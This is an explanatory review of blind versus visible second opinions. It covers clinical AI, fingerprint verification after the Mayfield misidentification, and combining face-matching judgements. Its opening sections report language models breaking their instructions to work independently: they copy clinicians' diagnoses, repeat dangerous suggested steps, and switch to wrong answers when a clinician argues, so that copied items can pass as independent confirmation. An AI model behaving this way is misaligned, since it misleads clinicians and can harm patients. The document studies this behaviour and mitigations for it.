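### A model that repeated the doctor's diagnoses

Under the system's instructions, the model was supposed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's input, but the researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs that it wasn't doing so. Everett and colleagues then took 29 cases from each group and checked whether the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the model had received the doctor's answers and in 3% when it had not. The 3% comes from comparing the model's blind lists with doctors'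 answers to the same cases, so it shows how much overlap to expect by coincidence.

A repeated diagnosis could still be correct, but the model normally listed five, so repeating all three of the doctor's left only two places for diagnoses the doctor had not considered. The synthesis also labelled each diagnosis as coming from the clinician, the AI or both, and a doctor could take "both" for independent confirmation when the model had only copied the doctor's suggestion.

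The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the sample covered only two of the six cases. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) later gave GPT-4o the trial's cases and instructions and found the same pattern with far more data. The model's list included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs when the prompt left out the clinician's answers and in 79.4% when it included them.

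The copying makes the trial's comparison of the two orders harder to interpret. When the AI came second, the doctor had judged the case blind but the model had not. The slightly lower scores in that group could mean that doctors made too little use of the AI's opinion after committing to an answer, or that the opinion was less useful. The trial had no group designed for both the doctor and the model to judge the case blind. Some participants pasted in only the case, against instructions, and so presumably received a blind second opinion.

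### Content steering in 21 model configurations

Lopez and colleagues use the term *content steering* for cases where a model includes diagnoses or recommendations that a clinician supplied and that the model would not have produced alone. This is harder to notice than open agreement, because the copied items look like the model's own analysis.

The researchers tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each configuration analysed every case 20 times in each of three conditions. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received a list of possible diagnoses and next steps from the journal's expert discussion. In the third, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from that list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. When they gave a model a clinician's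 list, they instructed it not to mimic the clinician.

| Change in how often the model listed the correct diagnosis | Expert input | Misleading input |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +20.4 points | −5.4 points |
| Most favourable result | +44.2 (Qwen3, non-reasoning) | +0.2 (Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning) |
| Least favourable result | +9.2 (Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning) | −29.8 (GPT-4o) |
| Configurations with a significant change | 21 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

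The gain from expert input may come partly from the models repeating the expert list. The list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model that copied all of it would have scored 100% without any reasoning. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from reasoning. But the models also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, which requires choosing among the items, not just copying them.

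But choosing a diagnosis from a list is easier than producing one. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 cases. Their average accuracy was 57.0% when they had to name the diagnosis themselves and 76.9% when they could pick from multiple-choice options. This gain is also about 20 points, and it came from a list that contained the right answer but no clinician's reasoning. The models and measures differ, so the close match is probably a coincidence, but a gain this large can occur without a clinician improving the model's reasoning.

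The misleading input was fairly mild because it left out the correct diagnosis without arguing against it. In another test, a simulated clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis after the model had chosen the right one. GPT-4o switched to the wrong diagnosis in 97% of runs, GPT-5 without reasoning in 46%, and GPT-5 with more reasoning in as few as 6%. But GPT-5 was also less likely to switch with reasoning when it had started with a wrong answer and the clinician argued for the right one. It switched in 86% of those runs without reasoning and in about 26% with reasoning.

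### What reduced the harm

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

Allowing more reasoning helped some models. For GPT-5, the loss from misleading input fell from 10.4 percentage points to between 1.7 and 4.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern.

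Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning worked more broadly. Lopez and colleagues tested it on three models and found that it recovered the diagnostic accuracy lost to misleading input while keeping the gain from expert input. A hospital could therefore add the statement to every request automatically, which matters because clinicians who have missed a diagnosis often don't know they should be unsure. But neither this statement nor a warning that the clinician was inexperienced reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

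A third method was to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful steps from the expert lists. The 32.1% counts any step that appeared at least once in 20 runs, so a hospital that normally asks the model once would start from a lower rate and see a smaller improvement.

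### Withholding the opinion instead of asking for independence

These measures are meant to limit the influence of a clinician's opinion that the model has already seen. Withholding the opinion removes that influence altogether. Both research teams instructed their models to work independently, but most of the models still copied the clinician.

Blinding a model is also much easier than blinding a colleague. The software can send the model only the case, save its answer, and then send a second request that includes the clinician's opinion and asks for a comparison. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues would hardly have noticed if the software had worked this way.

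Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" procedure for models that copy readily, in which the clinician obtains the AI's list before entering their own reasoning. The software can hide that list until the clinician has recorded an answer, so that both judgements are blind. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends that clinicians always record their judgement before seeing the model's, and that an independent second clinician review any disagreement.

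The organisation also has to keep a record of the model's first answer, because models, like radiologists, give up correct diagnoses. Fang and colleagues had models diagnose a case and then reconsider after receiving a wrong diagnosis attributed to either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. On 600 medical examination cases, average accuracy after reconsidering was 29.8% when the wrong diagnosis was attributed to clinicians and 51.5% when it was attributed to neighbours, though neither message contained new clinical findings.

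*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined blind answers by calculation, using separate lists of diagnoses from physicians and five language models for 2,133 cases. Each diagnosis was weighted by its position on the list and its source's past accuracy. When a model had missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. When the physician had missed it, the models listed it 31% to 51% of the time. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between physicians' and models' errors, similar to that between people and AI models judging synthetic images. Adding one physician generally improved even the combined answer of all five models, though these were early models and a physician may add less to current ones.

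### When the model needs to see the clinician's reasoning

On average, Lopez and colleagues' models gained far more from expert input than they lost from misleading input. But this comparison overstates the benefit of showing a model the clinician's diagnosis when the model is meant to be a second check. A second check helps only in the cases the clinician missed, and in those cases showing the model the clinician's diagnosis does harm.

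Suppose a doctor's list omits the correct diagnosis in 300 of 1,000 cases. At the rates Lopez and colleagues measured, GPT-5 without reasoning would list it in about 226 of those cases if it worked blind and 195 if it saw the doctor's list. Seeing the list would therefore make it miss the diagnosis in about 31 more cases. The increase would be about 89 for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. These estimates assume that the cases the doctor missed are no harder than average for the model, which is probably optimistic.

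Blind review can also do harm in the other 700 cases. GPT-5 would omit the correct diagnosis in about 170 of them, and a doctor who saw its list might abandon a correct answer. Sharing the doctor's list with GPT-5 beforehand would prevent many of these false disagreements. Sharing may be the better choice when the model resists misleading input or when nobody is available to settle disagreements.

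A model has to see the clinician's plan to check it for missing tests or unsuitable prescriptions. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomised trial of such a tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, with 103 clinical officers and more than 9,000 patients. GPT-4o read the officers' notes as they entered them and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credited the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect in an infant.

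Expert reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, failure was estimated to be less likely with the AI, but the difference could be due to chance. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at the same clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool.

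GPT-4o was among the most easily steered models in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, yet it seems to have improved care in the Kenyan trial. It had a different task there, looking for problems in the notes instead of writing its own list of diagnoses. The trial compared the tool with no AI, so it can't show whether a blind diagnosis would have caught more problems. A clinic could request a blind diagnosis first and then a critique of the plan. The model cost about four US cents per patient in the trial, so a second request would add little to the cost.

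In a real consultation, the model would not be fully blind even without seeing the clinician's diagnosis, because what the clinician asks, examines and writes down reflects what they already suspect. The other experiments largely avoided this problem by using written cases with the findings already supplied.

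## Verification of fingerprint identifications

Two fingerprint examiners can work from the same pair of images, so a laboratory can easily hide the first examiner's conclusion from the second. One image shows a *latent print*, a mark left unintentionally and often smudged or incomplete. The other shows a known print that police or another agency took from a person with ink or a scanner. The examiner has to decide whether the same finger made both.

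The usual procedure is called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. During analysis, the examiner studies the latent print and decides whether it has enough detail to be useful. During comparison, the examiner views the two prints side by side and compares the overall ridge pattern, the points where a ridge ends or splits, and sometimes finer details such as pores. During evaluation, the examiner concludes that the same finger made both prints (an *identification*), that different fingers made them (an *exclusion*), or that the evidence is inconclusive. During verification, a second examiner repeats these steps.

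Fingerprint examiners call visible second review *open verification* and blind second review *blind verification*. An open verifier may also see the first examiner's notes and markings, but a blind verifier may not, according to *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025). That document is from the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), a forensic standards body that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) administers.

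Leaving the conclusion off the form isn't always enough to make a verification blind. The FBI used to verify only identifications, so anyone asked to verify a print already knew what the first examiner had concluded.

### The Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of the fingerprints on the bag to other countries through Interpol. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes how the FBI matched one of the prints to the wrong man.

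Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's latent print unit, marked the print's features and ran a computer search of databases covering more than 47 million people. The search returned ranked lists of up to 20 candidates. Green decided that the fourth candidate on one list had left the print and, following normal practice, stopped comparing the others. At that point he had only an FBI number for the candidate, who turned out to be Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

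Green had shown the two prints to his unit chief, Michael Wieners, who thought the match looked good. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, to verify it. Massey knew that Green had made an identification. He waited to see Mayfield's original inked prints, then confirmed the identification on 19 March. Wieners concurred without doing a full examination. The upper left part of the latent print didn't match Mayfield's finger and gave Wieners "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch.

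According to the Inspector General's chronology, at least two more examiners looked at the prints informally. Both saw differences as well as similarities, and both later said they hadn't had time to complete the comparison. One may have mentioned concerns to Green in passing. Another unit chief reviewed the written report, but only for format and contents.

In its warrant affidavit, the FBI told the court that both Wieners and Massey had verified a "100% identification". A judge could reasonably have read this as three separate examinations, although one of the three people had mostly relied on the other two.

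The Spanish National Police reported a negative result on 13 April. Green and Wieners re-examined the prints, and by 15 April the laboratory was telling FBI colleagues that it was absolutely confident, although it didn't yet know why the Spanish examiners disagreed. Wieners went to Madrid on 21 April to present the FBI's case. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity but thought the upper left part and the ridges at the bottom didn't match. The FBI's representatives left expecting them to change their minds, but two Spanish officials later said that they had agreed only to look again.

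The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. Kenneth Moses, an outside expert appointed by the court, testified on 19 May that the print was Mayfield's but that the comparison had been "quite difficult". On the same day, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose fingerprint also matched the upper left part of the print. The court released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

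Ten of the features that FBI examiners had used to identify Mayfield also matched Daoud. Daoud's prints weren't in the database, so the computer could only return the most similar prints from other people. The database held so many people's prints that one was similar enough to mislead an expert.

### What the Inspector General concluded about verification

The FBI convened an international panel of fingerprint experts, some of whom thought knowing about Green's identification had tainted the verification. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General didn't find enough evidence to agree. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning. But he didn't depend on Green for work or promotion, and several colleagues said that another examiner's conclusion wouldn't have swayed him. The investigators also gave weight to the same mistake by Moses, who had no reason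 to worry about contradicting an FBI colleague.

Moses's error suggests that the mistake could happen without pressure from colleagues. It gives less support to the idea that seeing the first conclusion did no harm, because Moses was reviewing an identification that the FBI had already announced. The Spanish police, however, kept their doubts even after hearing the FBI's full case, so knowing the first conclusion doesn't always lead to agreement.

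Wieners told the investigators that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his own review. The Inspector General thought this revealed little about the FBI's verification procedure, since Wieners wasn't the formal verifier. His statement is still an expert's direct account of how colleagues' conclusions affected his judgement.

The report put more blame on bias from the known print. After finding the ten similar points, Green began to see further features in the blurred latent print that weren't there, because Mayfield's clear print suggested them. Hiding Green's conclusion from the verifier wouldn't have prevented this, since a blind verifier also compares the latent print with the known one. A better remedy is to have each examiner record the features of the latent print before looking at the known print. This applies "judge first, then see" within a single examination, and the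 FBI later required it.

The investigators were also concerned about how rarely verifiers disagreed. Every FBI examiner they interviewed said it was extremely unusual for a verifier to decline to confirm an identification. Disagreements were supposed to go to a supervisor or unit chief, but Wieners, whose unit had made thousands of identifications, hadn't had to resolve one since becoming a unit chief in 2001. First examiners may have been especially careful because they knew someone would check their work, or verification may not have been an effective check.

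### Error rates when examiners work separately

Experiments give some idea of how often blind verifiers would disagree. In a test that FBI and Noblis researchers published in 2011, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints, chosen to be challenging, without seeing anyone else's answers. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) summarises the results and reports a retest of 72 of the examiners about seven months later.

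In comparisons of prints from different people, examiners wrongly identified a match 0.1% of the time when they had judged the latent print good enough for an identification. They wrongly excluded a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of examiners made at least one wrong exclusion.

Five examiners made the six false identifications. In the published counts, none of the 143 other comparisons of the same six pairs repeated the error; 116 ended in exclusion and 27 were inconclusive. A blind verifier would therefore have caught all six, but the Madrid print shows that several examiners can misjudge the same pair, and six cases are too few to show how common such pairs are.

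Ulery and colleagues estimate that a second examiner working separately would catch 81% of wrong exclusions. The 72 retested examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8% of matching pairs in the first test. At that rate, one examiner would wrongly exclude 88 of 1,000 matching pairs, and a blind second examiner would repeat about 17 of those errors. If the two examiners' errors were uncorrelated, the second would repeat about eight. The error correlation is therefore about 0.11, well below the roughly 0.3 for physicians and language models.

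In the retest, examiners repeated only 30% of their own earlier wrong exclusions. Having the same person check again months later would therefore leave about 27 misses per 1,000, compared with 17 if a different examiner checked. A different examiner does better partly because some people make far more of these errors than others, so a randomly chosen verifier is likely to be less error-prone than the person who made the mistake.

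"Catching" an error here means only that the examiner didn't repeat it. Of the 226 wrong exclusions in the retest, examiners changed 47 to correct identifications and repeated 68. In the other 111 cases, they called the comparison inconclusive or judged the latent print to have no value. A laboratory would still need a way to resolve most of these disagreements.

The results support blind verification because they show that separate examiners usually make different mistakes. They don't show how much worse visible verification would be, since nobody in the test saw another examiner's conclusion. In the simple copying model, a verifier who copied 30% of the time would catch 57% of wrong exclusions instead of 81%. The 30% is only an illustration, and the test can't be used to estimate how often verifiers actually copy.

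### How often blind examiners disagree

However, the test makes the FBI's record of almost no disagreement look suspicious. When an examiner made an identification and rated the comparison as no more than moderately difficult, other examiners made the same identification about 85% of the time, compared with 55% for difficult comparisons. Most of the disagreements were about whether the prints had enough detail to support a conclusion. If FBI verifiers had been reaching their own conclusions, they would probably have disputed at least a few of the thousands of identifications.

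The difference may also have other causes. The test pairs were deliberately difficult, while much casework is easier. Also, before the reforms that followed the Mayfield case, an FBI supervisor could replace a verifier who declined to confirm an identification and leave no record of it. Some disagreements may therefore never have reached a unit chief.

After the Mayfield error, the FBI had different examiners recheck 16 earlier identifications from digital images without knowing the original conclusions. They confirmed all 16, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. If blind examiners agreed only 85% of the time, the chance of confirming all 16 would be about 7%, so the FBI's ordinary identifications were probably easier to reproduce than those in the test. But 16 cases are too few to rule out a disagreement rate of several per cent, which would still have produced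 many disputes among thousands of identifications. Knowing the first conclusion probably helped settle at least some borderline cases.

### Telling the verifier what to expect

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) tested this more directly in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects*. They divided fingerprint specialists into three groups. The control group received no information about earlier conclusions, the second received a report suggesting conclusions, and the third believed the conclusions came from an internationally known expert's own case.

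Seeing a conclusion made the specialists more cautious. Both groups that saw conclusions gave fewer definite answers, and fewer wrong ones, than the control group. In a similar experiment, however, people without fingerprint training tended to follow the suggested conclusion when it was wrong.

The result is evidence against the idea that experts simply copy the first decision. It doesn't show that visible verification is better, because a verifier who answers "inconclusive" more often will also confirm fewer correct identifications. Specialists who know they are in an experiment may also suspect that the suggested answer is deliberately wrong. By contrast, a verifier at the FBI in 2004 had good reason to expect that the first conclusion was right, and knew that colleagues rarely challenged one.

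The *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* measured accuracy with and without the verification step, under biased and unbiased conditions. Its design is closer than the 2011 test's to the comparison laboratories need, but OSAC wrote in 2025 that nobody had published a complete, well-designed study of the relative costs and benefits of blind and open verification. OSAC mentions one attempt at a direct comparison, by Grilli, Heinrich and Black in 2021, but says that it remained unpublished and would not answer every question.

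### The order of the candidate list

Even the first examiner may not be working blind. When a database search produces the candidates, the examiner sees the computer's ranking before comparing any prints. Facial recognition searches have the same problem.

In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) inserted 3,680 candidate lists, each with 15 prints, into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, even when the correct match was further down.

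A high rank is useful evidence if the software is good, so it makes sense for examiners to look at the top candidates first. The risk is that they also accept a match to one of these candidates on weaker evidence. Shuffling the list would remove this influence, but examiners would have to look through more candidates to find the right one. A laboratory could instead keep the ranking for the first examiner and hide it from the verifier, who needs to see only the two prints.

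Some members of the international panel thought that too much faith in the computer had contributed to the Mayfield error. The Inspector General disagreed, because Mayfield was only fourth on the computer's list and Green had rejected every candidate in several other searches. This is a good argument against simple deference to the software, but appearing near the top of the list may still have made a candidate's similarities look more convincing.

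Stopping at the first identification adds another risk. In the Mayfield case it made no difference, because Daoud's prints weren't in the database. If they had been further down the list than Mayfield's, Green would have stopped before reaching them, and a verifier who received only Mayfield's prints wouldn't have seen Daoud's either.

### How the FBI introduced blind verification

An FBI review team proposed that each laboratory report include one blind verification. The verifier would receive the real pair with a decoy latent print and a decoy known print. Up to 10% of these packages would contain only difficult non-matches, so the verifier couldn't assume there was an identification to find.

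The Inspector General thought this plan was flawed because, in a case with several identifications, the verifier would know which check was blind and might take less care with the others. The Inspector General recommended instead putting decoy non-matches into a small percentage of all verifications, so that examiners could never be sure which ones were decoys.

The FBI tried to create suitable decoys but found it difficult and slow. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) reports that the FBI instead required blind verification when a case produced a conclusion about only one latent print, whether that conclusion was an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. Because the rule covered all three, verifiers couldn't assume that the first examiner had made an identification. A single identification,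 as in the Mayfield case, needed both an ordinary verification and a blind one.

Supervisors chose the blind verifier from a different team to reduce the chance that the verifier had overheard discussion of the case. The verifier received unmarked photographs because screen images would have revealed that the prints came from a database search. Examiners told the investigators that they couldn't guess the first conclusion from these materials.

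Other identifications still received only an open verification, in which the verifier knew the conclusion and which finger to look at. Checking exclusions was optional outside the cases that required blind verification. This made sense if the priority was to avoid accusing an innocent person, but it left many exclusions unchecked. Wrong exclusions were far more common than false identifications in the 2011 test, and they can do serious harm by clearing a guilty person or keeping an innocent one under suspicion.

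The FBI's method of settling disagreements could weaken a blind check. The two examiners first discussed the case and tried to agree. If they couldn't, the dispute went to the unit chief and then further up. The Inspector General had warned in 2006 that one examiner might be "talked into" agreeing, and had suggested giving the case to new examiners. The FBI kept the discussions but required another blind verification of any identification that resulted from them. It also required examiners to record every disagreement in the case file, though not in the report it sent to the requesting agency.

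By 2011, all the examiners the investigators interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements over verification, and they said they felt free to disagree. Blind checks may have contributed to this change, but the FBI had also changed its training, its record-keeping and how it chose verifiers, and the interviews don't show how much each change contributed.

### The cost of checking every conclusion blind

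Besides the second examination, blind verification can require someone to prepare unmarked images, find a verifier who hasn't heard about the case and deal with any disagreement. A small laboratory may not have a suitable verifier available. A verifier who sees the first decision can also go straight to the finger that the first examiner identified and check the marked features, which should take less time.

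Resolving disagreements could be the largest burden of blind verification. In the 2011 test, the 72 examiners who later took the retest made 1,615 identifications, of which three were false. Even if blind verifiers had disagreed with only 15% of them, the laboratory would have had to resolve about 240 disputes, almost all over correct identifications, to catch the three false ones. Ordinary casework would probably produce fewer disputes, but it might also produce fewer false identifications.

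These disputes may be worth the effort. If another competent examiner looks at the same prints and can't reach a conclusion, a court should probably treat the identification as weaker evidence than one that two examiners made separately. Under open verification, the second examiner may resolve that doubt by trusting the first, and the court never learns that there was any doubt.

Records from the Houston Forensic Science Center indicate roughly how much work it would take to check every result. The Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE), a US research centre, reports that the laboratory received at least 20,494 prints in 2018. About 45% were good enough to search in the database, and 22% of the prints entered led to a potential identification. If examiners entered each suitable print once, that would be roughly 9,200 prints and 2,000 potential identifications.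 Blind verification of the identifications alone might be manageable, but checking the negative results as well would mean several times as many cases.

A laboratory can reduce the work of blind review by choosing which conclusions to check blind. The examiners' own difficulty ratings would help it choose identifications, since other examiners reproduced far fewer of the difficult ones. But Ulery and colleagues found that difficulty ratings didn't predict whether an examiner would repeat a wrong exclusion, so a random sample of exclusions would be a better way to find mistakes that examiners didn't suspect.

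OSAC's documents recommend blind verification in several circumstances but don't require it. In a 2025 statement, OSAC acknowledges that these recommendations lack supporting data and asks for research on both accuracy and cost, so that laboratories can decide when the extra work is worthwhile. The evidence supports blind checks for a single, difficult identification from a large database, because a false match is especially dangerous there and other evidence may be scarce. It is much less certain that a laboratory should use them for every clear print.

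### Testing a laboratory without warning its examiners

Houston also uses *blind proficiency testing*, which is different from blind verification. Staff mix made-up cases with known answers into the normal workload, so examiners don't know they are being tested. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) reports on 376 prints from 144 such cases. The examiners made no false identifications but did make other errors.

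This kind of test can also expose problems that verification would miss. According to a CSAFE summary (2025), the correct source appeared among the database's top ten results only 41.7% of the time. A second examiner who checks only the first examiner's conclusion about a listed candidate can't find the correct source if the search didn't list it. The laboratory would have to repeat the search, perhaps with a different examiner marking the features.

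*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) tested how well examiners judge candidates from the FBI's current search system. The study gave 156 examiners 100 pairs each, according to To and Cuellar (2026) in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. This is a more relevant test of cases like Mayfield's than one with randomly chosen non-matches, because a search picks out people whose prints look similar. But the study measured examiners' accuracy and how often they agree, and didn't compare verifiers who knew a colleague's conclusion with verifiers who didn't.

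A laboratory that already plants test cases could compare open and blind verification by attaching a false first conclusion to some of those cases and randomly assigning each case to one of the two methods. Because the laboratory would know the right answers, it could count how many errors each kind of verifier caught, how many correct conclusions they disputed and how long the work took. Examiners would believe they were doing ordinary casework, so they would have less reason to suspect a planted error than the specialists in the 2009 experiment.

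## Face comparison by examiners and algorithms

Some researchers have attached false conclusions to pairs of face photographs and counted how often people accepted them, but they tested volunteers instead of working examiners. Others have collected a person's judgement and an algorithm's separately and combined them by calculation. The combined judgements were more accurate than either source alone. The volunteers who saw an answer first did not achieve this improvement, but they were also far less skilled than the people whose judgements were combined.

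In *one-to-one face matching*, someone decides whether two images show the same person, much as a border officer compares a traveller with a passport photograph. People who easily recognise their friends are often bad at matching strangers' faces. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) puts the usual error rate at 10% to 20% for good photographs and above 30% for more realistic ones. It cites a study in which passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers scored from 57% to 95%.

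A facial recognition algorithm turns each face into a list of a few hundred numbers and calculates how similar two faces' lists are. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and a similarity score above it counts as a match. Automatic passport gates work this way and send anyone they can't match to an officer. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine travellers. European Union law requires people to verify some biometric matches.

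A judge can also give a rating instead of a yes or no, for example from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). An organisation can then average two judges' ratings.

### Averaging an examiner's rating with an algorithm's

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) provides the main evidence for averaging. In the study, 184 people compared the same 20 pairs of faces, 12 of the same person and eight of different people. The participants included 57 forensic facial examiners, whose comparisons can serve as evidence in court, and 30 facial reviewers, who do quicker comparisons to generate leads. Another 13 were *super-recognisers*, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The remaining participants were 53 fingerprint examiners and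 31 students, included for comparison. Everyone except the students had three months and could use image software. Four algorithms from 2015 to 2017 scored the same pairs.

Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy by the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. With 12 pairs of one kind and eight of the other, there are 96 such comparisons, so an AUC of 0.93 means ordering about 89 of them correctly.

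| Group | Median AUC | Nearest algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 0.93 | 0.96 (the better of two from 2017) |
| Facial reviewers | 0.87 | 0.85 (the other from 2017) |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | 0.85 (the same one) |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 0.76 (2016) |
| Students | 0.68 | 0.68 (2015) |

The researchers then rescaled the algorithms' scores to the range of the human ratings and averaged them with each examiner's ratings. With the best algorithm, the median AUC was 1.0, meaning that for at least half of the examiners, the averaged scores ranked every same-person pair above every different-person pair. Averaging the ratings of two examiners was significantly less accurate, and four examiners were needed to reach the same median.

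No examiner saw the algorithm's score or another examiner's rating, and the algorithm had no access to the examiners' ratings, so neither could influence the other's mistakes. But because no group of examiners saw the algorithm's score first, the experiment can't show how much less accurate such a group would have been.

The results for the 2016 algorithm support using a different kind of second judge. The algorithm alone was no more accurate than a typical fingerprint examiner, but averaging its rating with a facial examiner's worked as well as averaging two facial examiners' ratings, even though a second facial examiner would typically have been much more accurate. This is likely because the algorithm's mistakes overlapped less with the examiner's. But the 2015 algorithm, which was about as accurate as a student, did not improve an examiner's rating. Adding the second-best algorithm to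 an average that already included the best one did not help either.

The test was small, and the researchers picked pairs that people or earlier algorithms had found hard, so the gain on ordinary photographs could be larger or smaller. A perfect AUC means that some threshold would separate the same-person pairs from the different-person pairs, but a police laboratory has to choose its threshold before it knows the answers, so it could still make mistakes.

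### When an average corrects a mistake

Suppose an average above zero counts as a match:

| Truth | Examiner | Algorithm | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | −1 | +2.4 | +0.7 | Right |
| Different people | −3 | +1.4 | −0.8 | Right |
| Same person | −3 | +2.0 | −0.5 | Wrong |
| Different people | +1 | +0.6 | +0.8 | Wrong |

In the top row, the examiner leans weakly toward the wrong answer, and the algorithm's high score outweighs the mistake. In the next row, the algorithm is wrong, and the examiner's confident rating outweighs its score. If both had given only yes-or-no answers, each case would have been a tie for an arbiter to settle. Averaging can settle them because the wrong rating was also the less confident one.

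The third case ends in error because the examiner is confident but wrong. The examiners Phillips and colleagues tested rarely made this kind of mistake. They gave the top rating to 0.9% of different-person pairs and the bottom rating to 1.8% of same-person pairs. In the last case both judges are wrong, so averaging cannot help.

Ratings from people who always sound certain are harder to combine with anyone else's. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale, while super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident ends. If someone only answers +3 or −3, averaging their rating equally with an algorithm's score almost never changes their decision. Averaging can still improve the ranking of the pairs, because the algorithm's score separates the many pairs rated +3. This may partly explain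 why super-recognisers also gained from averaging in the 2018 study, which measured ranking. An organisation that needs yes-or-no decisions would have to adjust such ratings first or give them less weight.

### Volunteers who saw a random label

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers a paper test and excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity faces. The rest rated 12 pairs of strangers' faces on a seven-point scale of certainty. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a human for one group and to a computer for another. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels saw "same person" and half saw "different people", so the label gave no information about the right answer.

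| | Labelled "same" | No label | Labelled "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a different-person pair as a match | 25% | 19% | 17% |
| Recognised a same-person pair as a match | 72% | 70% | 66% |

Ratings on the seven-point scale averaged 0.39 points higher when the label was "same" than when it was "different". This average difference is small, but Howard and colleagues calculate that it was a full step near the middle of the scale, enough to change "I am not sure" to "somewhat certain". A border officer's doubtful cases would fall near the middle.

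The labels changed how much similarity the volunteers required before they called a pair a match, but had no clear effect on how well they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. This points to anchoring, because misdirected attention or reduced effort should have made them worse at this. An earlier team had suggested that labels distract people from the faces, but Howard and colleagues found no sign of that.

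As in the advice experiment described earlier, it made no difference whether the label came from a human or a computer. However, 18% of the volunteers asked about other people's ability to identify someone said they distrusted it, compared with 8% of those asked about computers.

Under the simple copying model, these volunteers behaved as if they copied a wrong label about 6% or 7% of the time. This estimate is rough because it relies on a comparison with a separate group. It probably understates the effect of a real system, because the labels were right only half the time and some volunteers may have noticed that they weren't worth following.

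### Volunteers who overruled an accurate system

The volunteers in Carragher and Hancock's five experiments had much better reason to follow the label. Each judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84. In most groups, volunteers could see a simulated recognition system's answer for each pair in the second set. The researchers told them to correct the system when they thought it was wrong. The real algorithm behind the simulation had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers reversed some of its answers, usually on the pairs closest to its threshold.

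| Accuracy of the system | Volunteers alone | Volunteers who saw its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6%, with similarity scores | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9%, accuracy not disclosed | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5%, wrong on easy pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5%, wrong on hard pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |

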